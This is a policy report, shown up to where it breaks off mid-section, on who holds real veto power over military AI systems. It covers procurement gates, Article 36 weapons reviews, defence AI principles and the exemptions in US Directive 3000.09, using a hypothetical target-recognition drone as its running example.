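# Who can stop a military AI system: responsible AI roles in defence procurement, testing and command

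## What responsible AI roles are and what counts as a veto

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan supply routes, recommend targets and steer uncrewed vehicles. Since 2020 several defence organisations have published principles for these uses and appointed people to apply them. "Responsible AI" usually refers to the principles, roles and procedures by which a defence organisation tries to keep its AI lawful, reliable and under accountable human control. The people involved include lawyers, test engineers, outside professors, programme managers, commanders and, occasionally, ministers. Their titles do not reliably indicate their power. An ethics adviser may have no say over any particular system, while an official who signs network security certificates can delay one for months.

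In this report, a veto is the power to stop a system from moving to its next stage unless a named higher authority overrules the refusal. Vetoes apply at gates, which are points in buying or fielding a system where it may not proceed until a required approval, review or test is complete. A waiver is formal permission to skip or postpone one of those requirements, so the strength of a veto depends on the rules on who may grant waivers.

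### From requirement to software update

To see where a military AI system can be stopped, suppose an army wants a small drone that films the ground and picks out armoured vehicles, using target-recognition software trained on many thousands of labelled images. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical military purchase into six phases: assessing the need, specification, the search for suppliers, selection, delivery and a final review. With AI, these phases often overlap and repeat. The drone will also be used and have its software updated after delivery.

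The army's planning staff begin by stating the requirement, including what the drone is for and whether its software will only advise an operator or also carry out attacks. Goussac and Boulanin argue that officials should ask at this point whether something without AI would do the job. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive governing its AI projects, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also requires the project team to assess ethical risk and take legal advice at the outset.

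A procurement team then turns the requirement into a contract, which sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove. Much of what later reviewers can do depends on this document. If the contract gives the army no right to inspect the training images, a tester who wants them two years later has to negotiate for them. The British directive recommends, but does not require, that teams consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. In the United States, a programme manager would run the purchase under a more senior portfolio head. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, who would probably oversee the invented drone.

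During development, the supplier's engineers make most of the choices. They select images, train the model and set the confidence level at which the system labels an object as a tank. The programme office funds and monitors the work. British teams must keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and verification by a different team, because a model that scores well on familiar images can do badly on new ones.

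Testers, some employed by the developer and some independent, then measure how often the software misses a tank or mistakes a tractor for one. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, found that each American service's test authority sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence, so the Navy does not presume that a model is good enough because it satisfied the Air Force. Testers normally report their findings, and somebody else decides whether they are good enough.

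Several people must sign off before the drone enters service. Lawyers carry out an Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An American programme may also need approval from top Pentagon officials under DoD Directive 3000.09 if the drone can attack by itself. Security officials authorise the software to run on military networks. Finally, a senior officer or official accepts the remaining risk and takes the drone into service. Responsibility transfers at this point, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require officials to document the transfer.

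Once the drone is in use, a commander decides where it flies and, within the rules of engagement, what to do when the software finds something. The unit also has to notice when conditions differ from those the designers planned for, such as snow when the training images showed summer fields. Engineers call the intended conditions the operational design domain.

Then the supplier retrains the model on new footage and sends an update. Someone must decide whether the change is small enough to install under the old approval or large enough to send the drone back to the testers and perhaps the lawyers. British policy requires tests of both old and new behaviour, because retraining can make a model lose skills it used to have, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. The decision about what counts as a small change may matter more than the original approval, because it has to be made for every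 later version.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The planning staff decide early whether the drone will advise or attack, and the two versions are legally different. The first is a decision-support system, which is software that gives people analysis or recommendations, including possible targets, and leaves the decision to them. Here, the drone sends a marked image to an operator, who decides whether to strike. The second is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense of the term. The operator launches the drone into an area, and the software selects a vehicle and attacks it with no further human action.

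The two drones are subject to different reviews. The senior American review is aimed at weapons with autonomous functions, and software that only recommends can fall outside it. Article 36 covers new "weapons, means and methods of warfare", but Goussac and Boulanin point out that the treaty does not define these terms, so advice-giving software may or may not qualify. Yet both drones can use the same recognition model, and an update to the control software could turn one into the other.

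The UK Ministry of Defence draws a comparable line between "robotic and autonomous systems" and "digital systems", and concedes that the distinction is not always clear. Its directive also gives a good reason not to treat systems that only advise as the safe option. Errors in a digital system can be harder to spot because the output is usually not physical, and a person who follows a plausible but wrong recommendation simply makes a bad decision. The ministry therefore advises teams to identify what other information the operator has, which is very little when the operator has one screen and a few seconds.

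American policy has the added difficulty of a basic disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, which Tan (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If an approval step applies only to autonomous weapons, this disagreement gives programme staff some room to argue that their system does not need approval.

### What the principles have in common

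The Pentagon adopted five AI principles in 2020. *A Closer Look*, a summary by its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), sets them out. The Pentagon later merged the JAIC into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) has five, and Australia's 2026 policy also has five.

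| Theme | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 | Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Responsible: personnel use judgement and care, and remain responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility: clear lines of responsibility and defined means of control | Accountable: every outcome traces to an identifiable official |
| Understanding | Traceable: auditable methods, data and documentation | Explainability and traceability | Understanding: suited to each person's role | Explainable: traceable link between inputs and outputs |
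| Reliability | Reliable: tested within defined uses, throughout the life cycle | Reliability | Reliability: includes robustness and security | Reliable and secure: performs against defined uses |
| Bias | Equitable: deliberate steps against unintended bias | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Switching off | Governable: ability to disengage or deactivate | Governability: same idea | No separate principle; control comes under responsibility | No separate principle; provision for failure comes under reliability |
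| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity | Human-centric |
| Law | Outside the five; existing law applies | Lawfulness | Outside the five; existing law is the foundation | A separate requirement, placed before the principles |

The columns overlap so much that an engineer who built the drone to satisfy one would have little to change for the next. The table is less helpful on who can stop the drone. The American principle on governability requires a means of deactivating it but does not identify anyone with authority to order this. The CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a web page online in late 2025, stated that the department does not develop or deploy AI systems "unless they are aligned" with the principles. That sounds like a veto that nobody holds, since the office described its own work as policy, tools and training.

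Britain's text comes closest to a personal right of refusal. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that duty holders, the people formally answerable for risky activities, should not accept responsibility unless they are satisfied that they have control in proportion to the risks. The officer due to take the drone into service could cite that principle and decline to sign. The principle does not specify what would happen next, or whether a more senior officer could find someone else to sign.

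### Five powers that often go under one name

Official descriptions of these roles tend to use broad verbs such as "oversee", "ensure" and "govern", which can refer to at least five different powers.

The power to advise is the weakest. The British ministry has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of academics, engineers, officials and a campaigner on weapons law, chaired by the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, it has no decision-making authority and is not a formal board. Its advice helped shape the British principles, but it works on policies and frameworks, and by the ministry's 2022 account it had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons. A panel member who objected to the drone could tell the chair but could not stop work on it.

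The next power is to require evidence. Each year the boards of the British ministry's main organisations must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit. Assurance means gathering evidence and using it to argue how far people can rely on a system. Someone who can demand the drone's test records will learn where it fails and can make things difficult for the programme. But the drone still enters service unless missing or bad evidence also blocks a signature.

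A person with power to impose conditions can approve the drone for limited use. The UK Ministry of Defence requires measures that bound a system's behaviour and mentions limits of place, time and function. The drone might be restricted to daylight, to open country, or to advising an operator. Many real disputes probably end in conditions, since both sides can claim some success. A severe enough condition amounts to refusal, because a unit that fights at night cannot use a drone restricted to daylight.

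A veto in the strict sense is the power to refuse consent without which a system cannot proceed. In Britain, the level of ethical risk determines who must consent, up to ministers in exceptional cases. The British directive also forbids adopting AI that cannot be assured to a tolerable level of risk.

The last power is to withdraw a system already in use. Someone who can refuse a system cannot necessarily withdraw it later, when the drone belongs to an operational command, soldiers have trained with it, and taking it away may expose them to danger. The British directive requires an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds to be withdrawn pending review, but the passage that creates this duty does not specify who gives the order. The ministry also calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", so its "musts" do not prove that every organisation already complies.

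### Delay, money and reporting

Several other kinds of influence can be mistaken for a veto, most commonly delay. Courtney reports that authorisation to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer in the American services. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that aims to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A six-month wait for authorisation could make the drone's software obsolete, but it would not mean that anyone had judged the drone unfit. An official who examines the software and declines to authorise it does hold a veto on security grounds. That veto is limited, because the same strategy created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

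Budget officials can end a project more thoroughly than any reviewer by withholding money. But they do not have to give a legal or safety reason, and a programme can often look for funds elsewhere. Funding decisions can also encourage the use of AI. Courtney quotes the January strategy as directing a resource review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy, so a cautious commander who leaves the drone out of an exercise may put the exercise's funding at risk.

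A duty to report informs people who may or may not be able to act. Australia's Accountable Officers, who are answerable for an AI capability at its current life-cycle stage, must monitor, address and report on how their teams detect and correct unintended bias and harm. Unlike "report", "address" implies some power to fix problems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains a clearer example of a duty only to report. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant temporary exceptions. They must notify two presidential advisers within 30 days of granting one, so the exception may already be in force when the advisers learn of it.

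### Five questions for judging a role

Five questions separate a working veto from these weaker kinds of influence:

1. Does the system need this person's consent to pass its next gate?
2. Who can overrule the refusal, or waive the requirement behind it?
3. Is the person independent of the programme that wants to deliver the system?
4. Does the person see the evidence early enough for it to matter?
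5. Is any refusal on record?

Suppose that in winter trials, the hypothetical drone's software keeps marking tractors as armoured vehicles when there is snow on the ground. The chief tester recommends against fielding the drone.

The programme needs the signature of the official who approves the drone for service, not the tester's consent, and that official may read the report and sign anyway. If the official refuses, a service chief or minister may be able to reverse the decision. If only departmental policy, rather than statute, required the winter trials, someone may have been able to waive them before the problem was discovered.

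The tester has no veto but is more independent than the approving official, who has one. The tester works outside the programme and gains nothing from delivery, and so is best placed to judge the drone. The official may have spent two years promising the drone to units at the front, and so has reasons not to veto it.

The evidence reaches both of them only after the army has signed the contract and taken delivery of the first aircraft. Fixing the problem then means collecting winter images that the supplier may have no obligation to provide. A reviewer at the requirement stage could have asked for those images at low cost, but nobody could have shown then that the drone failed without them.

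The drone in this example is invented, so it has no record of refusals. For a real system, evidence of a refusal could be a signed rejection, an auditor's account of one, or testimony to a legislature. That record could mislead, because a tester can change the outcome without a refusal. This would happen if the supplier heard about the problem with tractors and fixed the software before the approval meeting. A system with no recorded refusals may therefore have had strong reviewers or reviewers whom everyone ignored.

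### Why AI strains the chain

Defence ministries built this sequence of gates mainly for hardware. Goussac and Boulanin give the example of the F-35 fighter, a US Air Force programme that took shape in the mid-1990s and received its first aircraft in 2011. This slow process suits review because the requirement stays fairly stable and a physical system usually behaves the same way under the same conditions, so test results remain useful. Software that learns from data is harder to assess because trials cover only part of its possible behaviour, and engineers often cannot explain why it failed in a particular case.

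Updates cause the most obvious trouble, because an approval attaches to the version that was tested, while suppliers increasingly sell AI as a service and change it continuously through a cloud platform. Lawyers face a similar problem, because Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and nobody has defined when a retrained model becomes new. Britain now prefers to field a minimum version quickly and improve it in service. Goussac and Boulanin accept that this can work if officials assign responsibility at each decision point, but warn that it might otherwise fragment accountability. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. On paper, this lets the government block any material update to such a system, but a 30-day target may leave too little time to examine one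 properly.

Using commercial models moves important decisions out of the chain altogether. The drone's maker may well build its recognition software on a model that another company trained for civilian customers before the army had written its requirement. No military official had a gate at that stage. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that teams will struggle to assure such components as fully as bespoke software, and it requires suppliers to make a convincing case that third-party parts have not undermined confidence in the result. For civilian robotic systems, it also requires tests of the "military delta", the gap between the conditions the makers designed for and those of war, including an enemy trying to fool the camera. These demands are sensible, but they apply only after the underlying model has been built. An official who dislikes how it was made can limit its use or decline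 to buy it, but can seldom have it made differently.

Some software serves many purposes. A model that counts trucks for a supply officer can also nominate trucks as targets. The British ministry assigns its risk rating to each use rather than to the software, which seems the right choice but relies on someone noticing that the use has changed. The US Army's authorisation process has this effect almost by accident, because approval for an office network does not extend to equipment in the field, so each new setting requires another assessment. Courtney regards much of this repetition as waste. In his example, a maintenance model that the Air Force had certified for aircraft engines would need an entirely new evaluation before the Navy could use it on ship turbines. He proposes common certification so that services can build on each other's work. He is probably right about engine maintenance.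 For target recognition, however, each certificate that a second service accepts without a new evaluation removes one opportunity for somebody to refuse.

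## Legal review of new weapons

When Britain buys a weapon that foreign forces already use, its own military lawyers review it, even if the other state has already done so. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) explains that this is because states have different treaty obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently.

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. Membership is a poor guide to which states conduct reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons.

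### What the article requires

Article 36 is a single sentence, available on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) page *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. It covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare from the time a state first studies one until it adopts it, so the duty can begin while an army is only exploring an idea. The treaty does not define these terms, but Buchan gives the usual working definitions. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way forces use weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones.

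The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". It may not field a weapon that would be prohibited in all circumstances, but reviewers can attach restrictions to one that would be prohibited only in some. They must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, which may include human rights law if forces will use the weapon outside an armed conflict.

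Colonel Damian Copeland, a senior legal officer in the Australian Defence Force, described the traditional method of weapons review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Lawyers decide whether the item needs a review, then look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts it. Next they apply the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Finally, they may apply national policies that are stricter than the law. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use and leave the legality of each attack to the commander.

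Many objections to a weapon fall outside the legal review. A lawyer can find the hypothetical drone lawful even if it is overpriced, likely to start an arms race or, to many people, morally repugnant. A government can bring some ethical limits into the review through national policy, but Article 36 does not require it to. A reviewer also cannot create new rules. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call the review a procedural mechanism, which applies existing law and cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require.

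### Who reviews, and who has to listen

In Britain, lawyers from the navy, army and air force carry out the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank outside the three services' chains of command. According to the ministry's 2016 account, they review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when the ministry commits to buying it, and when it enters service. One lawyer follows the project and obtains the test results, including those from live firing. The procurement team checks the draft review for technical mistakes, and a second lawyer must approve and sign the advice. For urgent purchases, the first review may be oral, with full advice to follow. The lawyers normally serve three-year tours, so on a long programme the person who raised an early concern may have left before the weapon arrives.

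The UK Ministry of Defence calls the result of a weapons review "legal advice" and does not specify what follows if the advice is negative. The procurement team sees the draft, but the published procedure does not name an official who must accept the final conclusion. Nor does it forbid a minister from fielding a weapon after written advice that its use would always be illegal, though it is hard to imagine a minister doing so, for political reasons. The ministry has published the procedure but warns that individual reviews deal with classified material.

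Australia has made a firmer public commitment. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020), released in part under freedom of information law, required staff to involve Defence Legal, the department's legal service, at every formal decision gate for a new or "materially modified" weapon. It also required a legal review before the weapon entered service, but did not require a favourable result. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the Australian Government promised not to deploy any capability that Australia cannot use in accordance with its international obligations. A finding that the drone was unlawful in all circumstances should therefore prevent its deployment. The released passages of the instruction do not identify who receives such a finding, or who would settle a dispute between the lawyer and the programme.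 Australia has published its guide for reviewers, but Article 36 does not oblige it to publish their conclusions.

In the United States, the requirement comes from Pentagon policy. Buchan quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which refers to legal review of "the acquisition of weapons or weapon systems". This is narrower than Article 36, which also covers means and methods of warfare. The US Army had its own regulation on these reviews by 1979, which suggests that the individual services do at least part of the work. The quoted sentence does not specify who receives a negative review, whether it binds them or whether anyone publishes it. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, quotes a US statement that describes legal review of new weapons and then of each specific operation that employs them.

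A policy is easier to set aside than a treaty. The Pentagon's monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, so it might be able to waive a legal review that rests on policy alone. A waiver would not make an unlawful weapon lawful. Goussac and Liivoja also argue that the United States has a legal duty to review new weapons whether or not it accepts Article 36, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges every party to respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before fielding, but regards this duty as narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts at the study stage and covers all of international law. The United States has told other governments that it does not consider Article 36 to be customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

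### Australia's system of control

Australia presented a "system of control" for autonomous weapons in a 2019 working paper for UN talks in Geneva, listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. On this account, whether an army can use a weapon lawfully depends on both the weapon and a series of controls from design to use. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) describes the purpose of Article 36 reviews as ensuring that forces operate weapons "within acceptable systems of control". Australia's 2025 submission to the UN lists technical, legal and doctrinal controls, including tests, training and policies for particular capabilities.

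For the drone, the controls might include standards for the training images, winter trials, a software boundary that keeps it away from towns, operator training and a check after each mission. The lawyer would judge the drone together with these controls. Copeland describes three corresponding stages of legal work. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before it is used in conflict, and afterwards monitor it in service.

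The Australian Department of Defence's AI policy requires project staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system. The advice determines whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at which stages. At that point a lawyer can ask for winter images before anyone signs the contract. But the policy does not give lawyers a right to inspect projects that nobody has brought to them.

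Copeland also proposes an extra step, a "functional review" of the software's ability to perform targeting tasks. Reviewers would test it in scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They would apply the rules commanders must follow in an attack: distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. They might find that the drone can lawfully select vehicles in open country but not in a village. Australia added this step to its guide for reviewers and in March 2024 planned to try it for 12 to 24 months.

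This is a more realistic way to judge AI than inspecting the hardware, because so much depends on where and how people use it. It also makes the lawyer's conclusion depend on controls that other people have to maintain. If a unit under pressure switches off the boundary around towns, the drone is no longer the system the lawyer approved, even though the recognition model hasn't changed. A programme can also answer almost any objection by promising another control. Opinio Juris' *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024) treats the concept as an attempt to connect broad principles with performance figures, which requires a legal standard to measure the figures against. Without one, a lawyer who learns that the drone mistakes one tractor in fifty for a tank still has to decide whether that is too many.

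### Retrained models

After the lawyers approve the drone, the supplier retrains its model on winter images. Whether the lawyers review the drone again depends largely on how their rules define a change. British policy in 2016 called for further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Read literally, this covers most retraining, since the usual purpose is to change what the model can do. The Australian instruction of 2020 applied to material modifications. Buchan also favours a new review only after a material change, and rejects the view that lawyers must review AI weapons continuously. He gives two easy examples. Software that protects a state's own networks needs another review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, while a drone that engineers have made lighter to save fuel does not.

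The winter model is harder to judge because the drone still does the same job but may now mistake different objects for tanks, and nobody will know until testers compare the two versions. A rule based on material change therefore relies on an engineer to recognise the legal significance of a test result and call a lawyer. It would be safer for the original review to list the error rates and operating conditions on which approval depends, so that any update outside those limits goes back to the lawyers automatically.

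A model that keeps learning in the field produces no separate new version to submit for review. Buchan warns that such a system may develop unlawful behaviour that earlier tests could not have shown. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to reviews of cyber weapons for guidance, since those weapons also evolve. Even so, monitoring the system in service seems unavoidable. Goussac and Liivoja's argument from the Geneva Conventions is useful here because the duty to ensure respect for the law is not limited to "new" weapons and continues after fielding.

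### Software that suggests targets

Buchan argues that software is a means of warfare if it informs targeting, even when people make the final decision. That would include the software in the version of the drone that only marks vehicles for an operator, though this version may not be a weapon. He applies this argument to three systems that Israel, which is not a party to the Protocol, has used in its war with Hamas since 2023. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft to navigate would not qualify. Britain's position is similar, since its 2016 list of things that require review includes "software used for processing target data".

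The answer is less certain under American policy because that policy covers only weapons and weapon systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland treat a component as part of a weapon if it is integral to it. On that basis, Buchan counts the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as a weapon, since it runs without interruption from identifying a missile to intercepting it. With the advisory drone, the operator's decision interrupts that sequence. The 1979 US Army regulation was narrower still, limiting a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". British lawyers would review the advisory drone, but under the 1979 wording American lawyers might first encounter its software when advising on a strike.

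Australia accepts that Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare, but its duty to seek early advice refers to AI "in a weapon system". A project team could read that duty as excluding a separate targeting tool.

Even when lawyers review such software, the traditional method may do little to restrict its use. The operator can reject every suggestion, so the lawyers will nearly always find some lawful way to use it. A review that examined how many seconds the operator has to decide, and what other information is on the screen, would be more likely to produce a meaningful restriction.

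### A commercial model added to an old weapon

An army might buy a commercial recognition model to select targets for an armed drone that it already flies with a human pilot. Lawyers approved the drone's explosive charge years ago, and it has not changed. At a discussion reported by the ICRC, a Belgian officer took the view that review extends to weapons already in the arsenal if a modification, such as adding an accessory, alters their function. Under the British procedure, lawyers sometimes decide that an item, such as a new radio, needs no review of its own, and they record the decision. They still consider whether the item affects a weapon or vehicle enough to require a new review of that weapon or vehicle.

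Copeland's functional review suits this case well because it can follow the traditional steps when AI enhances an existing weapon. The lawyers could keep their findings on the explosive and concentrate on how the software chooses targets. But Goussac and Liivoja warn that companies may withhold information because of trade secrets or fear of liability, and that reviewers may lack the expertise to assess what they receive. The state remains responsible for the review even if the supplier holds most of the information.

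### Is this the strongest veto?

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, regard properly conducted reviews as a critical way to prevent the use of inherently unlawful autonomous weapons. One can go further and argue that legal review is the strongest veto in the whole process. The argument has four premises:

1. A state may not use a weapon that international law prohibits in all circumstances, and no minister or general can give permission to do so.
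2. Legal reviewers identify such weapons before they enter service.
3. Parties to the Protocol have a treaty duty to review, so a defence ministry cannot lawfully waive the review to save time.
4. The reviewers are independent of the programme.

If these are all true, a higher authority can overrule a tester's refusal but not a lawyer's, because no higher authority can make the weapon lawful.

Article 36 obliges the state to determine whether a new weapon is lawful, but does not specify who must decide. Buchan notes that a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander may conduct the review, provided they have the legal expertise. Because a lawyer's opinion is not itself law, a ministry that dislikes one lawyer's answer could ask another. If the second lawyer wrongly approves the weapon, an unlawful weapon would enter service. To make the veto as strong as the argument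 supposes, a government would need a further rule that the reviewer's negative finding stands unless a named senior authority rejects it in writing.

Secrecy makes it difficult to tell whether any of this happens. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of a committee report, records the Australian Human Rights Commission's complaint that Article 36 processes lack transparency and accountability. The commission pointed out that no mechanism enforces the duty to review weapons, and that states need not disclose the results. The committee nonetheless concluded that existing law, including Article 36, was adequate for AI in weapons.

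Governments reply that a review can reveal how a weapon performs and where it fails, which could help an enemy. Goussac and Liivoja suggest a compromise in which states explain when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply, but keep the outcomes confidential. Some of this is under way. Britain brought fourteen states together to compare procedures in 2015, and Australia has hosted expert workshops since 2023 and contributed to a UN website on legal reviews. Such openness helps to show that a review process exists, but not that it has ever stopped a weapon. Neither Britain's 2016 account nor Australia's 2025 submission identifies a weapon that lawyers refused or altered. Annual totals of approvals, restrictions and refusals would be informative and reveal little about any particular weapon.

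Relying on developers' test data is a more serious problem for AI than for older weapons. If nobody can explain a neural network's good results, they may be, in Buchan's phrase, "more luck than judgement". An enemy might also have tampered with the training data, or might alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. In Britain, the procurement team corrects the lawyer's technical understanding. This is sensible, but it means the review depends for many of its facts on people who want the weapon.

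Buchan replies that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer can confine the system to defensive use or stable environments, insist on direct human control, or refuse it. This is sound in principle, but it requires a lawyer who is prepared to treat missing evidence as a reason to restrict a weapon and who can recognise when evidence is missing. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, which the lawyer could then call on.

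The narrow scope of the legal question probably limits outright refusals more than anything else. Very few AI systems would be unlawful everywhere, since almost any drone could lawfully attack an isolated tank in a desert. The Human Rights Commission disagrees about the most autonomous weapons. It argues that software cannot understand the value of human life, and so arguably can never weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If that is right, lawyers ought to refuse any weapon that must make this judgement alone. Rain Liivoja told the same committee that existing law can in principle deal with new technologies, although many rules may need fresh interpretation.

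Article 36 also covers weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances, which gives the lawyer a reason to write restrictions. This is the better reply to the criticism that legal review is too narrow. A review that permits a drone in open country but forbids it near towns may save more civilians than an outright refusal that a minister then refers to another lawyer. The restriction will work only if it reaches the people who fly the drone and they cannot quietly remove it when the fighting moves into a town.

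## Senior approval of autonomous weapons in the United States

The Pentagon requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons in addition to the legal review. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before forces use the weapon. The rule comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). If the officials do not approve, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

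### What the directive permits

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, also lists a version from May 2017. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, when it had reached its ten-year deadline for renewing or cancelling such documents.

Opinions differed on how much had changed. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, calling the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated copy of the new text, Paul Scharre presented it as the first major update since 2012. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review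 without explaining how a programme should get one.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to control every attack. Press reports have often claimed that it does one or the other.

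Human judgement in this sense can come well before the weapon fires. A commander who studies a valley, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there and sends in a drone for one hour has decided where, when and why to use force. Under the directive, that may be sufficient even if nobody approves the individual strikes. The phrase "human in the loop", which many people associate with American policy, describes only weapons whose operators select the targets.

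Campaigners and defence analysts agreed on this reading in 2023 but drew different conclusions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure gave programme managers permission to proceed, since they now knew which criteria to meet. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and would do nothing to curb the spread of these weapons.

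### Which weapons need the review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. Weapons that an operator watches and can stop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the targets.

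Some technology falls outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already governed cyber systems. For weapons inside its scope, the directive exempts four classes from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
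2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by selecting only materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

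The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. In 2012, the Department of Defense had limited the defensive exemption to weapons protecting crewed installations or mounted on crewed platforms. The revision extended it to networked weapons located away from what they defend, and added an exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense pointed out that if an enemy jams the network, a remote supervisor may be unable to see what the weapon is doing or stop it. The weapon could then save lives by shooting down missiles, but it could also kill people by firing in error, as Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003.

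Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, was more concerned about the protection of uncrewed vehicles. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies is given an autonomous cannon to defend itself, then wanders near enemy tanks and fights them. The cannon would not have needed a senior official's approval, because tanks are materiel, even though they usually have people inside. The example stretches the meaning of "defending", but the directive does not define the word, and a drone deep in enemy territory could classify almost anything nearby as a threat.

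### Three weapons compared

A close-in defence gun such as the Phalanx protects a warship from incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at them faster than a sailor could give the order, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition. It needs no senior review if the ship has a crew, an operator can intervene, and the gun engages only materiel in the kinds of attack the exemption describes. The 2012 exemptions would not have covered the gun on an uncrewed ship, but the 2023 text does. A gun meant to select people on shore as targets would need senior approval on either kind of ship.

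A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area before diving on its target. It is semi-autonomous if an operator watches the video, picks a particular vehicle and orders the attack, and software then steers the munition into the vehicle. Such a weapon is exempt from senior review, even if its software suggested the vehicle. (The directive plainly exempts semi-autonomous systems, although the Congressional Research Service describes the review as applying to them too.) If the supplier adds a second mode in which the munition chooses its own target when jamming cuts the video link, the weapon needs senior approval, however rarely units expect to use that mode.

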